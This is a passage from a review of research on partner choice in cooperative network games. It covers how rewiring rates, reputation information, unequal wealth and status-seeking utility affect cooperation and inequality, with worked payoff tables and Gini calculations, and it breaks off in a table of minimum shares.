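About 65 percent of players cooperated in the first round at every rewiring rate. Cooperation then declined visibly at rates of 0, 30 and 100 percent and held fairly steady at 70 percent. The condition on benefits would predict the decline on the fixed network, since b/c was 2 and players started with about three neighbours each.

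Measured per player, these rates are closer to Wang and colleagues' than they look. A player in a group of 17 belongs to 16 pairs and, on average, makes the decision in half of the pairs selected. A rewiring rate of 10 percent therefore gives each player 0.8 decisions a round, 70 percent gives 5.6, and 100 percent gives 8. Wang and colleagues found a large effect with a single change a round, probably because their players could choose which partner it involved.

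Shirado and colleagues also measured how people responded to their neighbours. Their fitted curves give these chances of changing behaviour from one round to the next:

| Neighbours who cooperated | A cooperator starts defecting | A defector starts cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 10% |
| Half | 40% | 29% |
| All | 5% | 59% |

Cooperators switch to defecting more readily than defectors switch to cooperating. If every player's neighbours were a representative sample of the group, these responses would lower cooperation from 65 percent to about 16 percent, close to the level at which repeated games usually end. But cooperators rarely switch when nearly all their neighbours cooperate, so cooperation can last if cooperators keep away from defectors.

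Cooperators cut links to defectors faster than such links formed only at rewiring rates between 70 and 90 percent. At low rates, links were scarce in the early rounds, and people accepted almost any partner, including those who had just defected. They became choosier once they had more links, but by then many cooperators were surrounded by defectors and few pairs came up for reconsideration. At very high rates, cooperators quickly cut their links to defectors, but the defectors formed new ones just as persistently. Some defectors never switched to cooperating, however many links they lost.

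This account depends on defectors being able to link to anyone they choose. Shirado and colleagues expected different results if both players had to agree to a link, and Wang and colleagues' experiment supports that expectation. In one condition, players could change all 23 of their possible links every round, and cooperation was as high as when they could change five. That condition also had less favourable payoffs for links with defectors, which will have helped to raise cooperation.

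The exact best rate is uncertain. In Bara and colleagues' model, with a similar rule for links, a cooperator and a defector end up linked half the time however fast links change, so the rule alone does not produce a peak. Shirado and colleagues emphasize the rise and fall of cooperation rather than the figure of 70 percent. The same laboratory later reported benefits for wealth at intermediate rates in *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*.

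### Why people cooperate when partners can leave

The freedom to change partners could raise cooperation in several ways. People may start cooperating after someone drops them, cooperate from the outset to avoid being dropped, or cooperate to attract new partners. Cooperation may also last without any change in people's intentions, because cooperators end up together.

Some of the effect appears before anyone has lost a partner. In Wang and colleagues' games, more people cooperated in the early rounds when links could change than when they couldn't. Cooperation fell steeply as the last round approached, to the same low level as on fixed networks. Both facts suggest that many players cooperated for the sake of future partnerships.

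Only 10 percent of all changes to links were cuts. When people could change links every round, cooperators accepted about 40 percent of the proposals they received from defectors. Sorting came mostly from cooperators avoiding new links with defectors and defectors seldom proposing links to cooperators.

The payoffs explain much of this. A cooperator could use a change to gain a cooperating partner, worth 4 points a round, or to drop a defector, which saved 1 point. Two defectors each earned 1 point from their link, so they had no reason to separate. But payoffs don't explain everything. In some conditions, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round, so cutting links was almost the only use left for a change. When a few defectors appeared later, cooperators still tended to start defecting instead of dropping them, and defection spread through the group.

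Wang and colleagues then raised a cooperator's loss to a defector from 1 point to 5 and made two defectors lose 1 point each. Dropping a defector was now worth more than gaining a cooperator. The share of cuts rose to 22 percent, and cooperation approached 100 percent and lasted until near the end. In seven of the nine games with these payoffs and changeable links, cooperation was above 90 percent in nine of the twelve rounds. This is striking because the larger loss could easily have made people defect out of caution.

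On a fixed network, adding the same number of points to every payoff per link would not change a player's incentives. When links can change, it matters whether a link is worth more or less than no link. In the donation game, gaining a cooperating partner is worth b − c a round to a cooperator, and dropping a defector saves c. If changes are scarce, dropping a defector is better than adding a cooperator only when b is less than 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator would do better to add cooperating partners and keep the defector.

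Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, separated the threat of leaving from its other effects by mixing two sorts of link in one network. They put 334 students from two American universities into 20 groups. Each group played 12 rounds on a fixed network, 12 on a network where every link could change, and 12 on a mixed network where a random half of the links could change. The order varied. Students chose separately for each partner, and every three rounds they could replace one partner if the link was changeable. In half of the groups, students choosing a replacement could see how often each candidate had cooperated. Cooperation rates in the last three rounds were:

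| | No information on candidates | Information on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All links changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Half of the links changeable | 86% | 90% |
| Fixed network | 70% | 73% |

In the mixed networks, students cooperated 88.5 percent of the time on changeable links and 81.1 percent on fixed ones. The rate on fixed links was well above the rate in fully fixed networks. Fear of losing that particular partner cannot explain this difference, because a partner on a fixed link could not leave.

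Concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain it either, because the gap was much the same whether or not candidates' records were visible. Harrell and colleagues conclude that cooperation spills over from changeable links to fixed ones. Students whom a partner had just dropped cooperated more in the next round, including with fixed partners. This effect lasted only one round, and the statistical evidence for it is modest (p = 0.04). The partner's choice in the previous round had a much stronger influence. A student's odds of cooperating were about 25 times as high if the partner had cooperated, compared with about three times as high if the student had just been dropped.

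In *Costs for switching partners reduce network dynamics but not cooperative behaviour*, Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann (2014) charged players 10 or 50 cents each time they switched partners. Players switched less often but did not cooperate less. Cooperation should have fallen if it depended on partners actually leaving, so the result fits the idea that knowing a partner could leave is enough to keep people cooperative.

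A 50-cent switching cost may also be low enough that the threat to leave a defector remains credible. With the payoffs from Fehl and colleagues' experiment, someone who replaces a defector with a lasting cooperator gains €0.35 a round compared with continuing to cooperate with the defector, and €0.25 compared with defecting in return, so they would recover the 50 cents within two rounds. The experiment therefore shows that cooperation survives a moderate switching cost, but a cost that took most of the game to recover could have a different effect.

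Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that neighbours' behaviour had less influence on whether people took up cooperation in changing networks than in static ones. They suggest that someone surrounded by defectors may still want to cooperate to attract better partners. Selfishness remained contagious, which they attribute to cooperators' willingness to retaliate even when it lowers their own payoff.

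Moving away helps less if exploiters can follow or stay close. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid and could move into empty spaces. Being able to move had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating defectors next to them. Moving changes several neighbours at once, so a player can't drop one bad partner and keep the good ones, as they could by cutting a link.

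### What players know about partners and strangers

In most of these experiments, players could see something of how potential partners had behaved, so it was unclear whether cooperation came from the ability to change partners or from the wish to have a good record. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) tried to separate the two in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, with 2,675 participants. They varied whether the network was fixed or changing, whether it was clustered or random at the start, and how much players knew about others' reputations.

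Information about reputations affected whom people chose as partners, but how much they cooperated depended only on whether links could change. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* therefore says that reputation might not be necessary for cooperation.

Most studies make people take the same action toward all their partners. When people in this experiment could decide separately for each partner, they cooperated as much on fixed networks as on changing ones. Someone who can defect on one partner without hurting the others can punish that partner directly and has less need to cut the link. Part of the extra cooperation on changing networks in Rand and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from a restriction that people seldom face outside the laboratory. The restriction can't be the whole explanation, because Fehl and colleagues and Harrell and colleagues also let people treat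 each partner separately and still found more cooperation when links could change.

In *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues rejected the claim about reputation. They pointed out that even in the condition without reputations, players knew their current partners' last actions before choosing their own next action and which link to cut. They argued that cooperation would have declined if players had been given no information at all.

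The evidence came from an earlier experiment with 243 students in Madrid, who played 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25. In each round, a cooperator earned 7 points and a defector 10 for each neighbour who cooperated, and neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected. After each round, students could cut any of their links and propose up to five new ones, which the other student could refuse. Depending on the condition, they saw none, one, three or five of each student's past actions. Those who saw none knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones.

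When students had no information on past actions, cooperation fell from about 50 percent to around 20 percent, and they accumulated about 85 percent of all possible links. Cooperation stayed at about 50 percent when they saw one past action and 60 percent when they saw three or five. Students who saw past actions also held fewer links, because they turned down proposals from people with poor records and cut links with defectors. A student's chance of having a proposal accepted depended on the share of visible actions that were cooperative and on the most recent action.

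The results are compatible because the two sides mean different things by reputation. The students in Madrid who saw nothing could not tell which neighbours had defected, so they could not respond by dropping them. In Melamed, Harrell and Simpson's experiment, players could always identify a partner who had defected, and that was enough to sustain cooperation. Out-for-tat requires only this knowledge. Neither experiment shows that people need to know how strangers have behaved.

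Seeing candidates' records may still help somewhat. In Harrell and colleagues' experiment, cooperation was 3 to 6 points higher in the groups that could see them. Nobody chose new partners on the fixed networks, though, so the 3-point gap there needs another explanation. It may reflect chance differences between the groups or habits that students had picked up on the other networks.

The Madrid experiment also points to a problem with strict versions of out-for-tat. Links lasted only about three rounds on average, even when students could see past actions. Hardly anyone cooperated more than ten times in a row, and because students gave heavy weight to each other's most recent action, a generally cooperative student could lose several partners after a single defection.

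Information about others does little to promote cooperation if players can't use it to choose partners. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some learned only the outcomes of their own games, and others learned the outcomes of every game in the group. The extra information did not promote cooperation. *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) reports that charging for information can even reduce cooperation in a changing network.

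People may also choose partners for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as homophily, the tendency to link with people like oneself. In *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020) found that homophily raised cooperation, but also guided the choice of new partners, made networks more clustered and contributed to segregation between groups.

Gallo and Yan (2015) varied whether players could see one another's past behaviour and the network of links between them. Knowledge of the network alone had little effect on cooperation overall, according to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*. When players could see both the network and everyone's reputation, the most cooperative people formed their own community, cutting links to less cooperative players and refusing their proposals to reconnect. Each interaction inside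 the community was worth 23 percent more than one among the less cooperative players outside it.

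## How partner choice affects inequality, from 2015

Most of the researchers in the last section studied whether people cooperate more when they can choose their partners. From 2015, several teams designed experiments and models to find out how partner choice affects who ends up with the money. Partner choice increased inequality in some of these studies and reduced it in others.

Partner choice can raise inequality in three ways. Popular agents can collect more links than others, and each link brings in income. Rich or productive agents attract partners even if they are no more cooperative than anyone else. Agents that nobody wants as a partner earn nothing.

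### Popular agents and excluded ones

Suppose five agents form a star and all of them cooperate, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each link earns 2 for each of the two agents it connects, so the centre earns 8 from its four links and each outer agent earns 2. The mean payoff is 3.2. Four of the ten pairs of agents differ by 6 and the others don't differ, so the average difference is 2.4. Dividing half of that by the mean gives a Gini of 0.375, although nobody has exploited anyone. On a ring or a complete network, the same five cooperators would all earn the same and the Gini would be 0.

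Costs can widen the gap. A link cost of 1 would halve every payoff in the star and leave the Gini unchanged, but a living cost of 1 would leave the centre with 7 and the others with 1 each, raising the Gini to 0.55.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports a similar calculation for larger networks. If everyone always cooperates, the Gini is about 0.31 on networks where a few agents have very many links, and close to 0 where nearly everyone has the same number. Partner choice can make the number of links very unequal, and the cooperative leaders in Zimmermann and colleagues' model had up to nine times the average number.

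Excluding a defector can also raise inequality. If one outer agent in the star defects, it earns 3, the centre earns 5 and the other three earn 2 each. The Gini is 0.25, below the 0.375 when everyone cooperated. If the centre then cuts its link to the defector, the centre earns 6, the defector earns 0 and the Gini doubles to 0.5. It returns to 0.375 only if the defector starts cooperating and the centre restores the link.

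### Changing networks against fixed ones

Fixed networks also create inequality, because a defector can keep exploiting partners who can't leave. In *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018) compared inequality in fixed and changing networks by re-analysing 33 experiments from 18 published studies. Few of the experiments were large enough to give a clear answer alone, so they counted how often the Gini was higher in the fixed network. If changing links made no difference, this would happen in about half the comparisons.

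The fixed network was more unequal in 14 of 20 comparisons with networks whose players chose their links. A fair coin would land heads at least 14 times in 20 about 6 percent of the time. Adding the results of *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality* raised the count to 22 of 28, and a count of 22 or more would happen by chance 0.2 percent of the time.

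The second figure overstates the evidence because the comparisons aren't independent, as coin tosses are. All 20 original comparisons come from two publications, one of them Wang and colleagues' experiment, and several treatments share a control group. If one control group happened to be unusually unequal, several comparisons would be skewed in the same direction.

Inequality was also higher on fixed networks than on networks that the computer shuffled at random, in all seven comparisons. Some of the equalising effect may therefore come from meeting new partners, whoever chooses them. Information about people's past actions can counteract this effect. In the Madrid experiment from the last section, groups were significantly more unequal when members could see one another's past actions, and so turn down people with poor records, than when they couldn't.

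Leaving a defector may also produce less inequality than punishing them in other ways. When players could pay to punish each other, the Gini coefficient was higher in 10 of 11 comparisons. Poorer players did more of the punishing, although Tsvetkova and colleagues could not tell whether punishing had made them poor. Cutting a link, by contrast, is free in most of the partner-choice games.

### When some people start out richer

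*Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 1,462 people, in 80 groups averaging 17 members, started with different amounts of money. Each person began with about five neighbours. As in Shirado and colleagues' earlier game, a cooperator paid 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. After each of the ten rounds, the computer picked 30 percent of all pairs. One member of a linked pair could cut the link, and an unlinked pair could form one if both people agreed.

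In some groups, everyone started with 500 units. Other groups started with a Gini coefficient of about 0.2. In the most unequal groups, 30 percent of the players started with 1,150 units and the rest with 200, a Gini of about 0.4. Players in half of the groups could see their neighbours' wealth, while players in the other half could see only their own.

When wealth was hidden, the Gini settled at about 0.16 whatever its starting level. Cooperation tends to lower the Gini because it adds similar amounts to everyone's total. The gaps between people stay about the same but shrink relative to their totals, as with the 10 starting points in the opening section's example.

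Visible wealth slowed this process. In the groups that started most unequal, the final Gini was roughly 0.26, which was 0.10 higher than when wealth was hidden. In the groups that started at a Gini of 0.2, it was 0.04 higher, and in the groups that started equal there was no significant difference. Visibility also lowered cooperation by about 21 percentage points at every level of starting inequality, and left people with one fewer neighbour and about 490 fewer units on average.

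Nishi and colleagues traced the persistence of inequality to how the rich behaved. In the most unequal groups with visible wealth, players who were richer than their neighbours' average had about half the odds of cooperating that other players had. Most of this gap came from rich defectors who kept defecting, while poorer players kept paying to help them. In groups that had started equal, players who had become richer than their neighbours were instead more likely to cooperate.

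Players could change links in every condition, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of partner choice. It shows that people who are free to drop a rich defector may not do so often enough to close the gap. Visible wealth also doesn't always matter. In extra experiments with 1,200 people for *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks*, participants shared resources with their neighbours, and seeing how much each neighbour had received made no difference to inequality.

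### When rich people make better partners

In Nishi and colleagues' game, a rich cooperator was worth no more to a neighbour than a poor one. Outside the laboratory, a rich or skilled partner often has more to offer. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022), Melamed and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They put 1,080 people into 40 networks of about 27 members each and varied two things:

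- everyone started with 1,000 units, or starting wealth was unequal, with a Gini of 0.3;
- a gift was worth twice its cost to each partner whoever gave it, or was worth more the richer the giver was.

The game lasted 19 rounds, though the players didn't know this. In each round, a player gave the same amount, up to 50 units, to every partner. Every third round, a player could cut one link and propose another, which the other person had to accept. Players looking for a new partner could see each candidate's wealth and how much that person had given in the previous round.

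Players preferred richer candidates even when wealth made no difference to the value of a gift. When wealth did affect a gift's value, this preference was about twice as strong, and people with richer partners gave more. Richer players then kept more of their partners as the networks thinned out, so links became concentrated along with money.

Poor participants lost links as a result. By the end, 15.5 percent of the participants had no partners. The risk of ending up without partners was greatest where wealth was unequal and rich partners were more valuable, even though people there cooperated more. Poor participants could not make up for being poor by being generous.

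The effect on the distribution of money was small. Unequal starting wealth raised the final Gini by 0.044, and making rich partners more valuable raised it by 0.016, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Before calculating the Gini, Melamed and colleagues deliberately removed the additional units that rich givers created, which makes this a cautious estimate. The game also gave players only a few chances to change partners.

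### Choice among unequal partners

Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, directly compared play with and without partner choice. They put 336 people into groups of eight, who played 24 rounds in pairs. Each round, each person received either 75 or 25 units and decided how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by 1.7 or 1.3, depending on who had made it, and split the result equally between the two. A contributor got back at most 0.85 of each unit, so keeping everything earned more in any single round.

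Each group had two people of every type. If both partners contributed everything, each would earn:

| Own type | Partner 75 units, ×1.7 | Partner 75 units, ×1.3 | Partner 25 units, ×1.7 | Partner 25 units, ×1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 units, ×1.7 | 127.5 | 112.5 | 85 | 80 |
| 75 units, ×1.3 | 112.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 65 |
| 25 units, ×1.7 | 85 | 70 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| 25 units, ×1.3 | 80 | 65 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

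Every type earns the most with a partner of the top type, who has both advantages, and the least with one of the bottom type, who has neither. If everyone contributes everything, the group earns 600 units per round however people are paired, so pairing only affects how those units are divided. By the Lorenz formula, the Gini would be 0.14 if everyone met each type equally often and 0.28 if everyone always played with their own type.

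In half of the groups, the computer made everyone meet each type equally often. In the other half, people ranked the four types before every round. The computer paired people who had ranked each other's type first, then went down the lists to match everyone else.

Nearly two thirds of all first choices were for the top type. Since top types also preferred one another, they played together in 73 percent of rounds, and their pairings lasted almost ten rounds on average. When a top type met a bottom type, they typically parted after one or two rounds. Bottom types played each other in 67 percent of rounds, although they had put their own type first in only 17 percent.

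People also contributed more when paired with a top type (71 percent of their units) than with a bottom type (51 percent). Over the whole game, top types earned 327 units more when people could choose partners than when partners were assigned, and bottom types earned 142 units less. Average earnings were about 1,560 units.

When people could choose their partners, top types took 52 percent of the earnings from the shared pots, compared with 34 percent when they couldn't, while the bottom types' share was 9 percent instead of 20. The Gini for these earnings was 0.44 with choice and 0.24 without, and the Gini for the endowments themselves was 0.25. Cooperation declined over time with assigned partners and held steady with choice, but Stallen and colleagues found no credible difference in the groups' total earnings, so choice mostly moved money from some people to others.

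People in this experiment could see a candidate's type but not how that person had behaved before. A generous bottom type therefore could not build a good reputation, which probably made the sorting stricter than it would be among people who know each other. The stakes were also low, with decisions worth about one euro per person.

Snijder, Stallen and Gross (2024), in *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice*, repeated the test with 400 people who each made a single set of decisions, one for every type they might meet. In simulations of free choice based on these decisions, 88 percent of pairs were of the same type, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.30. The increase was much smaller than in the earlier experiment, but these participants did not have repeated rounds in which to settle into partnerships.

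Snijder and colleagues also used their data to work out the effects of restricting partner choice. In a population made up only of top and bottom types, forcing the two to mix would bring the Gini down to 0.14, while letting each type play only with its own would leave it at 0.28. Mixing would also lower total earnings. By the table's arithmetic, it would not do so if everyone contributed everything, so the loss comes entirely from people contributing less to partners unlike themselves.

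Another 100 people, who had no stake in the outcome, also arranged pairs. Those arranging pairs from top and bottom types mostly matched a top type with a bottom type, as did participants who were bottom types themselves. Top types more often paired like with like, which earned them more.

Sorting may also remove a reason for the rich to give. In Chiang's (2015) *Good Samaritans in Networks*, people on fixed networks shared their incomes with neighbours, and inequality fell significantly where the very rich and the very poor were linked. In the experiments with unequal types, free choice of partners tended to break those links.

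### Avoiding bullies

An advantage can also make an agent a worse partner. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates 20 agents who contest resources. As in Skyrms and Pemantle's model, each agent visits one other in every round and forms habits about whom to visit. The visitor and host then each play "hawk" (fight for the resource) or "dove" (give way). The higher-ranked agent wins any fight. In the table, the higher-ranked agent's payoff comes first.

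| | Lower-ranked plays hawk | Lower-ranked plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked plays hawk | f, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| Higher-ranked plays dove | 0.4, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The value of winning a fight, f, is between 0 and 1. When it is low, the agents settle on a convention that avoids fights, such as hosts giving way to visitors. Once f reaches 0.4, the top-ranked agent does at least as well by fighting as by giving way, whatever its opponent does, and it becomes a bully that always fights. If agents visit each other at random, more of them become bullies as f rises. Near 0.7, the convention breaks down, and the top half of the population always fights while the bottom half always gives way. Inequality is highest with random visits.

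When agents can choose whom to visit, they learn to avoid bullies. A visitor to a bully earns 0 by fighting and 0.4 by giving way, but earns 1 by fighting when the host gives way. A bully still earns 1 from its own visit each round, but nobody visits it. An agent that gives way at home to three visitors earns 1 from its own visit and 0.4 from each visitor, for a total of 2.2. If ranks never change, inequality falls, and low-ranked agents end up earning more than high-ranked ones.

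Foley and colleagues then let each agent's rank depend on its accumulated payoffs. An agent with many visitors earns more and rises in rank until it does better by fighting at home. It then becomes a bully, loses its visitors, falls behind the others and goes back to giving way, which brings visitors again. Every agent spends a similar amount of time at each rank. Over a million rounds, their total payoffs are equal, although some agents are ahead at any given moment. The cycles lead to fights in about 11 percent of meetings, compared with 31 percent when visits are random.

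### Why the results differ

The bullying model differs from the experiments on unequal types mainly in how one player's advantage affects a partner. A top type's 75 units and high productivity enlarge the pot for both players, so everyone pursues top types, whereas a high rank in the bullying model only helps its owner take more, so everyone avoids high-ranked players. Wealth in Nishi and colleagues' game had neither effect directly, but rich players who could see they were ahead tended to exploit their neighbours, which would give others a reason to avoid them.

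Avoiding someone also has different effects in each case. Someone with 75 units and a productivity of 1.7 loses nothing by refusing a bottom type when another top type is available, but could lose up to 47.5 units a round by accepting. Bottom types, however, would hurt themselves by refusing top types. In the bullying model, the weak gain by leaving the strong, because there is always a host who will give way. Nobody in that model can end up without income, since a host can't turn a visitor away. By contrast, Melamed and colleagues required consent for new links, and about one in six of their participants ended up alone.

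Players with a lasting advantage also have more time to attract partners. Stallen and colleagues gave people new endowments in every round according to a type that never changed, so losing a partner did not make a top type less attractive. Bullies lose their power only in the version where rank follows wealth. Losing it takes time, and the experiments lasted between 10 and 24 rounds. If agents change their visiting habits slowly, the cycles can become so long that they effectively disappear. Foley and colleagues suggest this may be why the rich often get richer in real networks.

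Partner choice also depends on what agents can observe. The simulated agents did not know anyone's rank and judged a host by what they had earned from visiting it, so they chose partners by behaviour. Stallen and colleagues' participants knew only others' types, so they had to choose by type. In Melamed and colleagues' experiment, people could see both wealth and recent generosity. They dropped partners mostly for not cooperating, but considered both wealth and generosity when choosing new ones.

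### Sorting among agreeable agents

Partner choice might reward cooperative agents without leaving the rest far behind if agents differ only in how willing they are to cooperate and how many partners they want. In *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 to 200 agents over 300 rounds. Each agent had a fixed "agreeableness", its chance of cooperating with a new partner. In later rounds with that partner, its choices depended partly on agreeableness and partly on how the partner had treated it before. Each agent wanted between one and ten partners. An agent with too many links cut some of them, and was more likely to cut links to partners who had defected on it.

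Agents received the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, minus a link cost κ of 2, so two linked cooperators gained 1 each per round and a cooperator linked to a defector lost 2. In populations of 100 whose agents weighed temperament and experience equally, the Gini coefficient was 0.183 and average earnings were 330 when agreeableness was balanced around the middle. When most agents were highly agreeable, the Gini coefficient was 0.135 and average earnings were 903. Agreeable agents in these latter populations were somewhat more likely to be linked to one another, and Abián and colleagues conclude that this sorting helps to reduce inequality.

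Their figures give only weak support to that explanation. The correlation between linked agents' agreeableness was just 0.08 in the population with the Gini of 0.135. When agents relied more on experience, the correlation rose to 0.17, but the Gini was slightly higher, at 0.153. They also didn't compare these results with a fixed network. Popularity mattered much more for individual earnings. In the balanced population, the number of partners an agent wanted had a rank correlation of 0.66 with its earnings, because each extra link was profitable on average.

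The lower Gini also came with a wider gap in points. A Gini of 0.183 with a mean of 330 implies that two randomly chosen agents differed by about 121 points on average, and a Gini of 0.135 with a mean of 903 implies a difference of about 244. Agreeable populations were more equal in relative terms because everyone earned much more, including those at the bottom. In populations of mostly disagreeable agents, every agent finished with a loss, and those who wanted the most partners lost the most.

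## Pairs, chains and connected networks as a cost rises, 2017 to 2026

In Abián and colleagues' simulations, the number of partners an agent wanted affected its earnings far more than its agreeableness did, but the researchers had fixed that number in advance. In other models, the number depends on costs. Raising the cost of a link, κ, usually thins a network out. In the connections model, for example, agents go from linking with everybody to linking with nobody as κ rises. From 2018, Jan Snellman, Kimmo Kaski and co-authors, mostly at Aalto University in Finland, published models in which raising a living cost, λ, has the opposite effect. Agents pay λ every round, and as it rises, the population goes from separate pairs to chains and then to one connected network.

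### Agents who want to be ahead

These agents care about status. Snellman, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling community formation driven by the status of individual in a society*, took this motive from the psychologist Alfred Adler, who thought that everyone strives for superiority over others. An agent's utility is its own wealth plus its lead over each of its neighbours:

U_i = v_i + Σ (v_i − v_l)

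Here v_i is the wealth of agent i, and the sum runs over its neighbours l. An agent with 10 units and two neighbours with 8 and 13 has a utility of 10 + 2 − 3 = 9. If the richer neighbour gains 3 units, the agent's utility drops to 6, although its own wealth hasn't changed.

The formula predicts what a responder will accept in the ultimatum game. Suppose two players with equal wealth divide 1 unit, and the proposer offers the responder a share a. If the responder accepts, it gains a and the proposer gains 1 − a, so the responder's utility changes by

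a + [a − (1 − a)] = 3a − 1.

If the agent refuses, nobody gains anything and its utility stays the same, so it accepts only if a is greater than one third. Snellman and colleagues point out that this is close to the roughly 30 percent that people usually insist on in experiments.

The one-third threshold assumes that a unit of lead is worth as much as a unit of wealth. If lead counts w times as much, the threshold is w/(1 + 2w). A responder who cares only about wealth (w = 0) accepts anything, one who cares almost only about lead demands nearly half, and a weight of 0.75 gives 30 percent. The threshold also falls when the responder has other neighbours, because accepting puts it ahead of them too. With k neighbours in total and equal weight on lead and wealth, the threshold is 1/(k + 2), so a responder with three neighbours should accept anything above a fifth.

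### A running account of every partner

Snellman, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Status maximization as a source of fairness in a networked dictator game*, put such agents on a network they could change. Snellman, Barrio and Kaski then added the ultimatum game in *Social structure formation in a network of agents*. Each round of this second model works as follows.

1. Every agent divides 1 unit with each neighbour, and offers all of them the same share x. Each pair therefore plays twice, once with each agent as the divider.
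2. With probability d, a game is a dictator game and the neighbour has to take what it gets. Otherwise it is an ultimatum game, and the neighbour refuses any share below its own threshold.
3. Every agent pays λ. Wealth cannot fall below zero, and an agent with nothing stays in the game.
4. Every agent updates its account of each neighbour, then cuts and forms links.
5. Every agent adjusts its offer and its threshold a little. It keeps moving them in the same direction while its utility rises and picks a new direction at random when its utility falls.

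The account A_ij records what agent j has done for agent i's status:

new A_ij = old A_ij + (k_i − n_ij + 1) × x_j − Δv_j

The middle term is the value of j's gift. It makes i richer by x_j and moves i ahead of each of its k_i neighbours by the same amount, except for the n_ij neighbours who are also j's neighbours and get the same gift. This term drops out if i refused j's offer. The last term, Δv_j, is the change in j's wealth over the round, which counts against j.

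Agent i cuts its link to j if A_ij is zero or negative. Two unlinked agents form a link if neither has a negative account of the other. For example, suppose i has three neighbours, one of whom is also a neighbour of j, and j gives 0.4. If j ends the round 1 unit richer, A_ij changes by 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. If j ends it 1.5 units richer, A_ij changes by −0.3, although j treated i the same way in both cases.

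This rule has two odd consequences. A link that ends with a negative account never comes back, because an account changes only while the two agents are linked. Agents can also cut links that benefit them both, because the account ignores the money that i keeps when it divides with j, which i would lose without the link. For example, two agents who are linked only to each other, give nothing and have no living cost each earn 1 unit a round from the link. But each sees the other getting richer, so they separate, and both end up worse off by their own measure of utility.

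### From pairs to one network

Snellman, Barrio and Kaski ran this model with 100 agents for 10,000 rounds, with dictator and ultimatum games equally common. At λ = 0.3, the agents were mostly in separate pairs. At λ = 1.1 they formed longer chains, and at λ = 3.0 they formed a connected network in which many agents had more than two partners.

The first of three measures used to locate the change is the average degree, the mean number of partners per agent. It is 1 if everyone is in a pair. A chain of n agents has n − 1 links, so its average degree is 2 − 2/n, and closing the chain into a ring raises it to 2. An average above 2 means that some agents have at least three partners, and Snellman, Barrio and Kaski took this as the start of a complex network.

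The second measure is the average path length, the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents. It is about 34 in a single chain of 100 agents but only a few in a network where everyone has several partners. Path length therefore peaks when the chains are longest, just before links between them create shortcuts.

The third measure, which physicists call susceptibility, is the average size of the component an agent belongs to, excluding agents in the largest component. If the other components have 2, 2 and 4 members, the average is (4 + 4 + 16)/8 = 3. Susceptibility rises as chains lengthen and falls once the largest component has absorbed them.

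In the pure ultimatum game, path length and susceptibility both peaked sharply near λ = 0.6. In the pure dictator game the peaks were broader and came near 2. With a mixture of games, the change came in between:

| Living cost λ | Share of dictator games at which the average degree passes 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 85% |
| 1.75 | 99% |

The agents form chains when the share of dictator games is larger than this, and denser networks when it is smaller. An equal mixture crosses the line at about λ = 1.1, so the second of the three networks, with its long chains, shows the population almost exactly at the point of change. The line's position is less certain near the pure dictator game, where it is about λ = 1.8 by these figures and 2.1 by a second method of estimating it.

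### Why a living cost adds links

Snellman, Barrio and Kaski explain the threshold by the number of partners an agent needs. Two linked agents divide 2 units a round, so if they make similar offers, each gains about 1 unit. An agent then needs more than λ partners to come out ahead, and once λ passes 2, the two partners it has in a chain are no longer enough. In the ultimatum game some offers fail, so each partner brings in less than 1 unit and agents need a third partner at a lower living cost. For failed offers to explain the threshold's whole drop from 2 to 0.6, about 70 percent of offers would have to fail.

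The arithmetic is right, but the agents can't act on it because their rule for links doesn't depend on whether they can cover their living costs. An agent with no money carries on as before. The living cost affects links in another way, which Snellman and colleagues had noted in the earlier dictator-game model. It makes every partner poorer, and the account records a partner's loss as a favour, so a higher λ makes agents less likely to cut their links.

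The account formula shows how many partners can survive. Suppose every agent has k partners, none of them shared, and gives a share x in dictator games. Each agent's wealth then changes by k − λ a round, and each account changes by (k + 1)x − (k − λ). Links last if x is greater than (k − λ)/(k + 1), which gives these minimum shares:

| Partners per agent | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1.1 | λ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
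| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

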